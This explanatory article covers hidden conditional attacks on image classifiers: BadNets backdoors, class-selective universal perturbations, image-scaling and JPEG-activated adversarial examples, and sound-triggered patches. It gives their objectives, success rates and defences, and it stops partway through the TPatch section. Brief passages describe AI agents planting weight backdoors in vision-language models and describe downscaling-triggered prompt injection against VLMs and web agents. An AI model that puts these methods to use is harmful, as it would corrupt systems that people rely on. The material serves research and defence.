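# Hidden conditional attacks on image classifiers

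## Adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors, and what a condition adds

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed-limit sign". A hidden conditional attack makes the classifier give a particular wrong answer under a particular condition, both chosen by the attacker. The rest of the time, the classifier works as it should. The condition might be that the picture shows an object of a certain class, that a signal reaches the camera, or that the owner compresses the model to fit on a phone. Researchers have studied such attacks since about 2017, largely because many organisations download a finished model or pay someone else to train one, and then check it by counting its mistakes on a sample of pictures. This check does not detect the attack if the condition never holds in the sample.

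### From pixels to a class

A digital image is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 brightness values; a colour photograph is a longer list, with three values for each pixel. The usual classifier today is a neural network, which is a function $F_\Theta$ that takes such a list $x$ and returns one score for each class. The symbol $\Theta$ stands for the network's parameters, or weights, of which a large network has many millions. The calculation runs through a series of layers:

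$$a_i=\phi(w_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i)$$

Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output $a_{i-1}$ by a table of weights $w_i$, adds constants $b_i$, and applies a non-linear function $\phi$, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The image is $a_0$. A last step, softmax, turns the final numbers into positive scores that add up to 1, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score.

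Developers normally collect images with correct labels and run a training algorithm that adjusts the weights $\Theta$ step by step to shrink the gap between the network's scores and those labels. A big enough network can fit its training images without learning anything that carries over to new ones, so developers test it on labelled images kept out of training. The network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly.

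A buyer can run the same check. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who sends the design of a network to an outside trainer, gets the weights back, and accepts them if the accuracy on a private test set reaches a threshold $a^*$. This is a sensible test of how often the network errs on pictures like those in the test set, but the user doesn't inspect the weights or try other kinds of pictures.

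### What the attacker has to control

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, numbered AI 100-2. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks partly by what the attacker can do, and lists six "capabilities".

| What the attacker can change or use | NIST's term | What it allows |
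|---|---|---|
| The image that reaches a finished model, or the scene in front of the camera | Testing data control | Adversarial examples; showing a trigger to a backdoored model |
| Some of the training images | Training data control | Poisoning, including the kind that plants a backdoor |
| Training images, but not their labels | Label limit | "Clean-label" poisoning, in which every label looks right |
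| The weights | Model control | Planting a backdoor directly |
| The training program or its libraries | Source code control | Planting a backdoor while training for someone else |
| Answers to questions put to the model | Query access | Searching for adversarial examples from outside |

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that an untampered model misclassifies it. The attacker does not need any role in training. With white-box access, meaning access to the weights, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the score of the class they want (the target class) and shift all the pixels in the directions that raise it, often too little for a person to notice. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to estimate those directions from repeated queries. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev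 and colleagues. The attacker can also build the altered image against a substitute model and hope that the real one makes the same mistake.

The alteration can also be a physical object. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Here the attacker changes the scene instead of the image file, which is harder because the pattern has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change.

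Poisoning means changing the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Some poisoning makes the model much less accurate overall, which an ordinary accuracy test will usually detect. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on only a few chosen images, so overall accuracy hardly changes. The NIST taxonomy uses the word more broadly and includes direct tampering with a model's weights, which it calls "model poisoning".

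A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model before the victim has the finished version. Once the model is in use, the attacker activates the behaviour by adding a trigger, which can be a pattern, object or signal. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. This requirement is a little too strict even by their own account, since they also describe backdoors that come in through the training code or the weights.

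Recent work has made it much more practical to plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes a method in which AI agents edit the weights of a vision-language model (a model that takes both pictures and text) and design a matching trigger that people cannot see. The method uses no training or poisoned data. The agents changed fewer than 0.03% of the weights for under $30 in model usage, and clean accuracy stayed high. The attack success rate was 93% to 100% on models that screen images for prohibited content and 78% to 100% on models that read text in images. Gu and colleagues had already listed setting the weights by hand among the things a dishonest trainer might do, though they poisoned the data in their own experiments.

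The six capabilities don't include control over what happens to a model in deployment. An owner may compress a network or convert it for different hardware after all testing is finished. An attacker who expects this can prepare weights that misbehave only after the change. The owner then creates the condition for the attack without further help from the attacker.

### A definition

An attack can be conditional whether the attacker alters images, poisons data or tampers with weights.

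Gu and colleagues formalized a backdoor's condition as a function $\mathcal P(x)$ that equals 1 if image $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. Whenever $\mathcal P(x)=1$, the backdoored network must give the answer the attacker picked, which must differ from an honestly trained network's answer. The only other requirement is that accuracy on the user's test set stays at or above a threshold $a^*$.

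Two changes make this general enough for the other attacks. The condition has to be able to depend on things outside the picture, and the behaviour without the condition needs a stricter description than "accurate enough". Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer to image $x$ when there is no attack. Let $f_A(x,s)$ be the answer once the attack is in place, where $s$ stands for the relevant circumstances apart from the picture, such as a signal at the camera or whether someone has compressed the model. Let $t(x)$ be the answer the attacker wants. An attack is conditional on the predicate $C$ if

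$$f_A(x,s)=\begin{cases}t(x)\neq f(x) & \text{when } C(x,s)=1\\ f(x) & \text{when } C(x,s)=0\end{cases}$$

The attack $A$ may change the weights or the image. If it changes the image, $f(x)$ is the model's answer to the original. For an ordinary adversarial example, $C$ always equals 1, because the altered image is meant to fool the model wherever it appears. For a simple backdoor, $C$ equals 1 exactly when the trigger is in the image. For a backdoor that works on only one source class (the true class of the attacked image), $C$ equals 1 when the image contains the trigger and also shows, say, a stop sign. If the condition is compression, $C$ depends only on $s$, not on the image's content.

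It helps to keep the trigger and the condition apart, since the trigger is something the attacker does to a picture in order to make the condition true. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, define a trigger as a function $\pi$ that turns an image into a slightly different image, with two properties:

$$d(\pi(x),x)\le\varepsilon_1,\qquad P\big(f(\pi(x))=y_t\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon_2$$

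In words, the new image is close to the old one under some distance measure $d$, and the model assigns it to the target class $y_t$ with a probability close to 1. Their example trigger blends a faint pattern $\tau$ into the picture, $\pi(x)=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\tau$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, no pixel changes by more than 0.1. They concede that the distance requirement is awkward for some triggers, such as ones that warp the whole picture slightly. These two lines don't specify how the model should treat pictures without the trigger, which is the other half of a conditional attack.

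### Why one number is not enough

Real attacks fit the definition only approximately, so researchers report rates. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that give the attacker's result when the condition holds. A classifier that labels every picture "speed limit" would score 100% on stop signs by this measure, but no buyer would accept it. High clean accuracy isn't enough either, because a classifier that hasn't been attacked has it too. A hidden conditional attack needs both a high success rate when the condition holds and normal behaviour when it doesn't.

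The joint success rate is the share of images on which the attack works when the condition holds and has no effect when it does not. The two separate rates do not determine it. Suppose an attack works on 90% of images when the condition holds, and has no effect on 90% of the same images when it does not. The joint success rate could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how many images fail both ways. In general, if the two rates are $a$ and $b$, the joint rate lies between $a+b-1$ and the smaller of the two. To measure it, a tester has to run every image both with and without the condition.

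Clean accuracy is also only a rough check on the lower line of the definition, which requires each answer to stay the same. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of a test set can disagree on as many as 20% of the pictures if they get different ones wrong. A tester with an attack-free copy of the model can compare the answers one by one, but most buyers don't have such a copy.

### BadNets and the marked stop sign

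In the classic example of a backdoor, from 2017, Gu and colleagues imagined a dishonest trainer who must return a network of exactly the design the customer ordered. If the trainer could choose the design, they could easily use one network to classify the picture and another to detect the trigger and overrule the classifier. With a fixed design, both functions have to fit into the same set of weights.

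Poisoning the training data was enough to implant a backdoor. The researchers copied a random portion of the training images, pasted the trigger into the copies, labeled them with the output they wanted, and trained as usual on the enlarged set. On handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner worked as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the poisoned images, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of the images that carried the pixel.

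Their better-known experiment used photographs of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the classifier was supposed to label a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign.

| Sticker used as trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs classified as speed limits |
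|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues judged that all three backdoored networks would pass a customer's test of overall accuracy. The backdoors were less well hidden when accuracy was broken down by class. The network with the bomb trigger lost 12 points on speed-limit signs, which might well have made a customer suspicious if they knew roughly what to expect for each class.

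A sticker on a sign can somewhat confuse even a network without a backdoor. In a variant of the attack that aimed for any wrong answer, the yellow square lowered such a network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, and lowered the backdoored network's to 1.3%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This shows that the backdoor can work with a physical sticker as well as with pixels pasted into an image, but one photograph of one sign doesn't show how often it would.

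Some of the effect persisted after retraining. When the researchers retrained the final layers of a backdoored US-sign network on clean data to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

An attacker who uses road-sign stickers to fool an untampered classifier has to compute a pattern that happens to exploit the model, and must use whatever pattern results. A backdoor attacker instead trains the model to respond to a pattern chosen in advance, which can be as innocuous as a yellow square.

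BadNets is outdated as an attack, but researchers have long used its basic method, pasting a trigger onto training images and giving them a false label, to test defences. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that the vast majority of defences had been tested only against attacks of this outdated type, in which the attacker controls the training labels. A good score against BadNets is therefore weak evidence that a defence works against newer attacks.

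### Why a bigger test set does not help

Suppose that the condition does sometimes arise by itself, in 1 image out of 100,000, and that a tester draws 10,000 images at random. Each image lacks the condition with probability 0.99999, so the probability that all of them lack it is

$$0.99999^{10{,}000}\approx 0.905$$

The test will miss the condition about 90% of the time. The tester would need about 300,000 images for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Even then, a single hit would probably go unnoticed, because it would add one mistake to the roughly 30,000 that a classifier with 90% clean accuracy already makes on a test of that size.

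This is still the favourable case for the tester, because the condition occurs naturally with some frequency, so enough testing will eventually include it. It applies to backdoors that respond to ordinary things. The final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, describes attacks in which the trigger is a feature that photographs already contain, such as a red car (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*).

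An attacker who invents the condition can choose one that never occurs in ordinary data. Before choosing a bright pixel in the corner as their trigger, Gu and colleagues checked that this corner was dark in all the ordinary digit images. The natural frequency of such a condition is zero, so the probability of missing it is $(1-0)^n=1$ for a test set of any size $n$. More digits from the same source would make the estimate of clean accuracy more precise but would give no information about the backdoor. According to the NIST glossary, for a trojan to be effective, its trigger "must be rare in the normal operating environment", since users would otherwise notice the failures.

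A tester who doesn't know the condition can't simply create it and has to use other methods, such as searching for an input change that would act as a trigger (trigger inversion) or examining the parameters for signs of tampering without running the model on any images (weight analysis). These methods may well find something. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measured the traces that existing attacks on image classifiers leave in the images, in the network's internal features and in its parameters. The common measures of stealth gave conflicting results, so an attack that looks invisible by one measure may be conspicuous by another.

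### Evidence from outside the laboratory

People do attack image systems in real use, mostly by crude means. None of the following examples depended on a hidden condition. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that verifies identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of others. In a later fraud case, a man got past the same service with wigs. A study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages examined 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and the study found no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

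Real poisoning attacks have also occurred, but the cases in the NIST document do not involve image classifiers. The targets were Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Google's spam filter for Gmail, and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders could submit, so the attackers did not need direct access to the training data.

The most direct statement on backdoors comes from Reese and colleagues, who wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Part of their evidence is that people had run TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They also describe two kinds of incident that involved no known trigger. Some repository models carried conventional malware, and press reports said that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of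 TikTok, had allegedly sabotaged the training of models by tampering with code.

There is no known case of such an attack, but some may have gone unnoticed. Detection methods miss some backdoors, so a clean scan of a repository cannot rule them out. A victim would also have trouble recognising a successful attack, because they would see only one wrong answer from a system that already makes mistakes.

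Attackers do have opportunities to tamper with what models are trained on. Reese and colleagues describe research on large image collections whose pictures are hosted on many separate web domains. Some of those domains expire, and whoever buys one can replace the pictures that future users will download and train on. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security study (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and model files can lead AI coding agents to run an attacker's code, which is the same supply-chain problem in a different kind of system. *TrojanMaxxing* puts the price of a working image backdoor below $30, so cost is no longer a convincing reason to expect attackers to stay away.

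## Altered images that fool a classifier only in some circumstances

An adversarial example that always works is fairly easy to catch. If a pattern on a camera lens makes a classifier wrong about everything, the operator will soon notice. In *Hidden Conditional Adversarial Attacks*, Byun, Shim and colleagues (2022) argued that statistics or a human inspector can detect adversarial examples more easily because they disturb a model unconditionally. The researchers proposed adversarial examples that take effect only if the input image meets a condition fixed in advance, and they named this type of attack. They reported that it works on two standard collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). Their abstract doesn't name the conditions, explain the method or give success rates, so the numbers have to come from similar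 attacks.

An attacker who edits pictures one at a time has little use for a condition on what the picture shows, since they can leave the other pictures unaltered. A condition becomes useful when the attacker does not control part of the process. For instance, the same pattern may fall on every picture a camera takes, or someone else may resize the picture after the attacker sends it.

### An objective with two parts

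Let $\delta$ be the perturbation, a list of small changes to the pixel values. The loss $L(F(x+\delta),f(x))$ measures how far the model's scores on the altered picture are from supporting its original answer $f(x)$. It is close to zero if the model still gives that answer confidently, and large if the model now prefers another. In an ordinary attack, the attacker makes this loss as large as possible. In a conditional attack they raise it where the condition $C$ holds and keep it low everywhere else:

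$$\max_{\delta}\;\;\mathbb E_{C=1}\big[L(F(x+\delta),f(x))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{C=0}\big[L(F(x+\delta),f(x))\big]\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Each $\mathbb E$ is an average over pictures. The last part limits the change in each pixel value to at most $\varepsilon$, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. If the condition is something like resizing, $x+\delta$ in each term stands for the picture as the model receives it.

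The same $\delta$ appears in both terms, so they pull against each other. A toy model shows how one perturbation can nevertheless satisfy both. Suppose a positive score means the right answer, and

$$\text{score}=1-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c+d-1)$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, $d$ is the size of the perturbation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

| | Condition absent ($c=0$) | Condition present ($c=1$) |
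|---|---|---|
| No perturbation ($d=0$) | 1 | 1 |
| Perturbation ($d=0.8$) | 1 | −0.6 |

When both ingredients are present, $c+d-1$ is 0.8 and the score drops to $1-1.6=-0.6$. With only the perturbation, $c+d-1$ is −0.2, which ReLU turns into zero. The score then stays at exactly 1, so a tester would see no change in the model's answer or its confidence.

A linear model has no such threshold. Its score is $w\cdot x+b$, and adding $\delta$ changes it by $w\cdot\delta$, the same amount for every picture. The effect can still be conditional, because an equal shift can flip only the pictures whose scores were already low. Take $\text{score}=1-0.5c-d$, again with $d=0.8$. The score is −0.3 with the condition and 0.2 without it, which are the signs the attacker wants. But the condition alone lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, and the perturbation alone lowers it to 0.2, so each leaves a visible trace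 that is absent in the ReLU model. A deep network contains a great many such thresholds for an attacker to search through.

### One pattern that spares most classes

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any picture, instead of computing a new one for each. The original versions, from 2017, fooled a network on pictures of nearly every class. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) looked for a pattern that would cause mistakes only on pictures from classes the attacker chose. The attack's condition is the picture's true class, and any wrong answer counts as a success.

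A pattern computed only from pictures of the chosen classes also greatly reduces accuracy on the others. With five chosen classes out of the hundred in CIFAR-100, such a pattern cut accuracy by 63 percentage points on those five and by 54 points on the other 95. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the damage spreads, but it means the attacker needs the second half of the objective.

At first the protective term outweighed the attack, because they drew training pictures at random and 19 out of 20 came from classes they wanted to spare. Accuracy dropped by only 8 and 2 points. When they instead took half of every training batch from the chosen classes, the drops grew to 49 and 17 points.

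The choice of loss also mattered. For a picture from a chosen class, the attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{chosen}}=\max\Big(0,\;z_c(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq c}z_i(x+\delta)\Big)$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $c$ is the class it predicted before the attack. This loss reaches zero as soon as any other class overtakes $c$, and then stops influencing the pattern. A loss without that floor keeps pushing the score down long after the attack has succeeded, at the expense of the classes the attacker wants to spare.

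The table gives some results, calculated from the accuracy drops Zhang and colleagues report. ResNet and VGG are families of network designs. No pixel value changed by more than 10 in the CIFAR pictures or 15 in the ImageNet ones.

| Chosen classes and network | Accuracy on chosen classes | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seven of ten (ResNet20) | 90.8% → 9.5% | 93.6% → 88.9% |
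| CIFAR-100, five of 100 (ResNet56) | 65.2% → 16.2% | 70.4% → 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100, twenty of 100 (ResNet56) | 68.2% → 33.0% | 70.7% → 48.6% |
| ImageNet, aircraft (ResNet152) | 86.0% → 7.3% | 78.3% → 62.2% |
| ImageNet, space objects (VGG16) | 56.7% → 36.7% | 71.6% → 53.1% |

The pattern aimed at aircraft clearly discriminates between classes, but the one aimed at space objects hardly does, with accuracy drops of 20.0 and 18.5 points. Even the aircraft pattern isn't well hidden. The aircraft group covers only three of ImageNet's thousand classes, so accuracy over the whole collection would fall from about 78% to about 62%, and anyone who measured accuracy on pictures carrying the pattern would notice the drop. It is stealthy only compared with a pattern that attacks every class, such as the one Zhang and colleagues also built, which fooled the same network on 90% of pictures.

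The researchers used the difference between the two accuracy drops instead of the joint success rate, which doesn't apply here because no picture can both show an aircraft and not show one. The difference was 62.6 points for aircraft on ResNet152.

An attacker doesn't need much data for this. With 100 pictures per class, less than a tenth of the training set, the aircraft pattern still lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 52 points on aircraft and 15 on other classes. Knowledge of the model matters more. An aircraft pattern computed on VGG16 lowered the closely related VGG19's accuracy on aircraft by 40 points, but ResNet152's by less than one. A pattern computed on ResNet152 did transfer to VGG16, but less selectively, lowering accuracy by 55 points on aircraft and 25 on everything else.

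According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), members of the same group later crafted a pattern that makes a classifier mistake one source class for a target class the attacker chooses. In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2022) applied the same two-part reasoning to models that label every region of a picture. They too wanted to preserve the labels they weren't attacking, because a badly damaged output makes an attack easy to spot.

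To expose such a pattern, a tester has to use pictures that carry it. The model itself is untampered, so its clean accuracy on files from an archive will be normal. A tester should photograph known objects through the installed camera and count mistakes class by class, because losing three classes out of a thousand would barely change the total. The tester can also average many pictures, since the pattern is the same in all of them. If the brightness at a given pixel varies between unrelated pictures with a standard deviation of about 60, the average of 900 pictures has a standard deviation of only $60/\sqrt{900}=2$, so a fine-grained pattern with a strength of up to 15 should in principle stand out.

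### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Most networks accept pictures of one fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, and software shrinks larger pictures to fit. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, showed that an attacker can prepare a large picture of a sheep that turns into a picture of a wolf, but only when a program shrinks it to a particular size by a particular method.

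Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out why this is possible. Suppose a program shrinks a row of $n$ pixels $s$ to $n'$ pixels $d$, and let $\beta=n/n'$. Each new pixel is a weighted average of the old pixels near one position:

$$d_p=\sum_u w(p\beta-u)\,s_u$$

The weights $w$ are zero outside a narrow window, which moves along the row in steps of $\beta$. If $\beta$ exceeds the window's width, the pixels between window positions have no influence. In an example that Quiring and colleagues draw, only three of nine pixels have any influence.

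The effect is stronger in two dimensions. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, just copies one pixel from each block. To shrink a picture from 1,120 by 1,120 pixels to 224 by 224, it takes one pixel from each block of 25. The attacker can therefore paint the wolf into 4% of the pixels and leave the sheep in the other 96%. Other common methods give weight to a few more pixels, so the attacker has to solve for the smallest change $\Delta$ to the sheep picture $S$ that yields the wolf picture $T$:

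$$\min_\Delta\;\|\Delta\|_2^2\quad\text{with}\quad\|\text{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Xiao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 1% of the maximum pixel value, so the shrunk picture is practically identical to the wolf. The classifier correctly labels this shrunk picture "wolf", so the altered pictures are not, strictly speaking, adversarial examples. Quiring and colleagues point out that the attack would work even on a network that no adversarial example could fool.

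The attacker needs to know only the size and method of the scaling step, which can be found by trial and error, and nothing about the network. Xiao and colleagues considered 600 combinations of 100 sizes, two software libraries and three methods. They covered them all in 150 queries by putting four test pictures in each query, with each picture legible only under its own combination. For their main test, they hid a sheep in each of 935 photographs from 17 categories, none of which showed sheep or similar animals. The image-recognition services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as their most confident label for every photograph. Microsoft's Azure returned the tag "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of them. All four companies acknowledged the problem when the researchers reported it.

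The attack can fail if the program crops, blurs or rotates the picture before shrinking it, because the hidden pixels may no longer be where the scaling step reads them. The picture also needs enough surplus pixels to hide the change in, and a dark picture hidden in a white one leaves visible specks. Konrad Rieck, who co-wrote *Adversarial Preprocessing*, said in a TU Braunschweig press release (2020) that nobody had yet reported a real case.

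A defender can expose the attack by comparing the picture before and after scaling. Xiao and colleagues counted the pixels at each brightness in both versions and measured how similar the counts were. The similarity was 0.96 for an ordinary sheep picture and 0.50 for the one with the wolf hidden inside. These counts ignore where the pixels are, so an attacker could choose a hidden picture with a similar mix of light and dark. The researchers therefore added a second measure, based on how far pixels of each brightness lie from the centre, and both measures worked in most cases.

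Another check is to shrink the picture again with a method that averages every pixel in a block. In the example with blocks of 25, altering one pixel by the full 255 shifts the block's average by only about 10, so this version still shows a sheep and the two shrunken versions differ. For the same reason, a different scaling method can prevent the attack as well as detect it. Quiring and colleagues also developed a filter that cleans exactly the pixels the scaling step will read, and it withstood attackers who knew about it. In the later *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) reliably detected attacks that replace the whole picture, even when the attacker adapted to the detector, and did well on attacks that alter only a small part.

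Scaling attacks can be fixed more thoroughly than most other attacks on image classifiers. Scaling is a short, well-understood calculation, so researchers could find the exact flaw and remove it. Nobody has managed to do this for the networks themselves.

### Adversarial examples that resizing or JPEG activates

The weakness of a scaling attack is that the shrunk picture looks nothing like the original. An attacker can avoid this by combining the two kinds of attack, so that the picture looks the same to a person before and after processing but only the processed version fools the network. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) had already treated the scaling step and the model as two vulnerable parts of one system.

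Tan, Cai and Asif (2024), in *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, made single perturbations whose effect depends on how someone processes the picture. Write $T(x;\theta)$ for the picture after a transformation with setting $\theta$, such as scaling to half size. The attacker picks several settings $\theta_i$, assigns an answer $y_i$ to each, and solves

$$\min_\delta\;\sum_i L\big(F(T(x+\delta;\theta_i)),\,y_i\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

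If $y_i$ is the true class, the picture is harmless at setting $\theta_i$. Otherwise, $y_i$ is a target class. Tan and colleagues averaged the loss over a small range around each $\theta_i$ so that the attack would not depend on one exact setting.

In the main test on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, each perturbation had to produce a different wrong answer at each of three scales, and no pixel value changed by more than 8. With white-box access to ResNet50, the attack success rate was 87% around half size, 99% around full size and nearly 100% around one and a half times full size. Large vision transformers, a newer type of network, were harder to fool, with average success rates of 66% to 73%.

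That test contained no harmless setting, so it shows control but not concealment. An experiment on object detectors, which find and label things within a scene, provides better evidence of concealment. The perturbation was meant to hide every object when someone zoomed in by a factor of 2 to 2.5 and change nothing at lower magnification. On the detector YOLOv3, it hid 95.2% of objects at the higher magnification and left 99.0% detectable at the lower. If both rates refer to the same objects, the attack worked as intended in both ranges on at least 94.2% of them. On DETR, a transformer-based detector, the rates were 53.8% and 77.0%, so under the same assumption the attack worked in both ranges on between 30.8% and 53.8% of objects.

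In these white-box experiments, the attacker knows the model and chooses the settings. In *CAA*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) added an attack that requires neither and works on unfamiliar networks with unknown scaling and compression settings. They describe their camouflaged adversarial examples as the first of their kind, which is hard to reconcile with the pictures Tan and colleagues had made two years earlier.

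One method relies on the fact that shrinking a picture and saving it as a JPEG both remove fine detail. (This is different from compressing the model, which attackers exploit in another way.) The attacker adds a broad, gradual pattern that fools the classifier and a fine-grained pattern that cancels its effect. Shrinking or compressing the picture removes most of the fine pattern but leaves the broad one, so the processed picture fools the classifier. Unlike a printed patch that needs a signal aimed at the camera, the picture needs no further action from the attacker, because the victim's own software does the processing.

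Zou and colleagues first train a second network to generate the broad pattern. They vary the scaling and compression during training, and mix in extra fine detail so that the pattern still works if processing leaves some detail behind. Then they adjust the fine layer in 100 steps. Before processing, the altered picture should produce nearly the same internal features in a network as the original picture does, and after processing it should produce features like those of the broad pattern alone.

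The researchers tested the attack on one ImageNet picture from each class, at 448 by 448 pixels and with no pixel value changed by more than 16. Their "camouflage success rate" is the share of attacked pictures that a network still labels correctly before processing. It was over 97% on the network used to craft the pictures, and averaged 63.0% on other ordinary networks and 84.3% on networks trained to resist adversarial examples. After processing, the average attack success rate reached 96.3% on resistant networks. The pictures also got past a detector of adversarial examples 89.2% of the time, about four times as often as those from rival attacks.

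Concealment and attack strength compete here as well. With no camouflage steps, the attack success rate was 92.8%, and networks labelled only 7.2% of the unprocessed pictures correctly. After ten steps, the figures were 91.6% and 37.2%, so the early steps improved concealment a lot and weakened the attack very little.

The 63.0% is a weakness because more than a third of the pictures already fool an unfamiliar ordinary network before anyone has resized them. A defender who runs uploads past a few unrelated networks and looks for disagreement would probably catch many. The camouflage also helps only if the defender inspects the picture before shrinking or compressing it, which is an awkward assumption in the threat model. Most networks need a small input of fixed size, so an inspection network set up in the usual way would shrink the picture too and activate the attack during the inspection.

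Methods that catch scaling attacks don't work on these pictures. Zou and colleagues tried the two techniques from *Decamouflage* (2020), which look for pixels that stand out from their neighbours and for telltale spots in the picture's frequency spectrum. Both detected an ordinary scaling attack but missed the camouflaged example. The attack also succeeded 94.3% of the time against one well-known denoising defence, because denoising removes fine detail and the harmful pattern is broad.

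A better test is to classify each picture as it arrived and again at a range of sizes and JPEG qualities, then compare the labels. An ordinary picture should nearly always keep its label. A camouflaged example should change its label between the original and the processed copies, and one of Tan and colleagues' pictures may go through several labels. The range has to be wide enough. Enlarging pictures by up to one and a half times, for example, would have missed the detector attack that began at two times. For routine protection, it is simpler to place the detector after the resizing step, so that it examines exactly what the classifier receives. By then the camouflage is gone and only an ordinary adversarial example is left, which the detector may still miss.

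The same trick works on models that read both pictures and text. *Chameleon* (2025) showed this with instructions that take effect only after downsampling. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) reports that the attack succeeds less often when the system shrinks pictures less. Its success rate fell by 41 percentage points on average when the final size rose from 64 to 128 pixels.

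## Printed patches that stay harmless until a signal arrives

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, such as a sticker or poster, that makes a classifier that hasn't been tampered with give a wrong answer when the pattern is in view. The patch replaces a small part of the scene rather than slightly changing every pixel, as a universal perturbation does, so the attacker doesn't have to keep the change faint. People can see the patch, but they may mistake it for street art, and many image systems run without anyone watching.

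Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the method. They looked for the patch $p$ that solves

$$\max_p\;\mathbb E_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here $A(p,x,l,t)$ is the picture $x$ with the patch $p$ pasted in at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as rotation or resizing, and $\hat y$ is the target class. Averaging over many pictures, locations and transformations favors patches that work in scenes the attacker has never seen. In one demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put a printed sticker on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

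Brown and colleagues believe that the patch exploits how the classification task is set up. A photograph may contain several things, but the network has to output one class, so it learns to pick the most prominent one. The patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, worked much less well. On a commercial app that the researchers had not trained the patch against, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

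An ordinary patch affects every camera that passes it, including any used by people looking for patches. An attacker can make a patch more selective by tying it to the object's class. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) describes one such patch, DT-Patch, which redirects only chosen classes to other labels. The patches in the rest of this section depend instead on something the attacker does at the scene.

### A patch that responds to blur

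*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024; first presented at USENIX Security in 2023) describes a patch that takes effect only when the camera's picture blurs in a particular way. The attacker puts the patch at the roadside and causes the blur with sound, so they can target one car without affecting the others.

Many cameras have a motion sensor and a stabiliser that compensates for shaking. Sound of a suitable pitch makes the sensor's tiny moving parts vibrate, so the sensor registers movement when the camera is still. The stabiliser then "corrects" for this movement and smears the picture. Zhu and colleagues modelled the smeared picture $\hat u$ as the average of $N$ shifted copies of the sharp picture $v$:

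$$\hat u_{i,j}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}v\big(i+\Delta i(n),\;j+\Delta j(n)\big)$$

The shifts $\Delta i$ and $\Delta j$ move back and forth along a line, so the blur has a direction and a strength, which is the largest shift in pixels.

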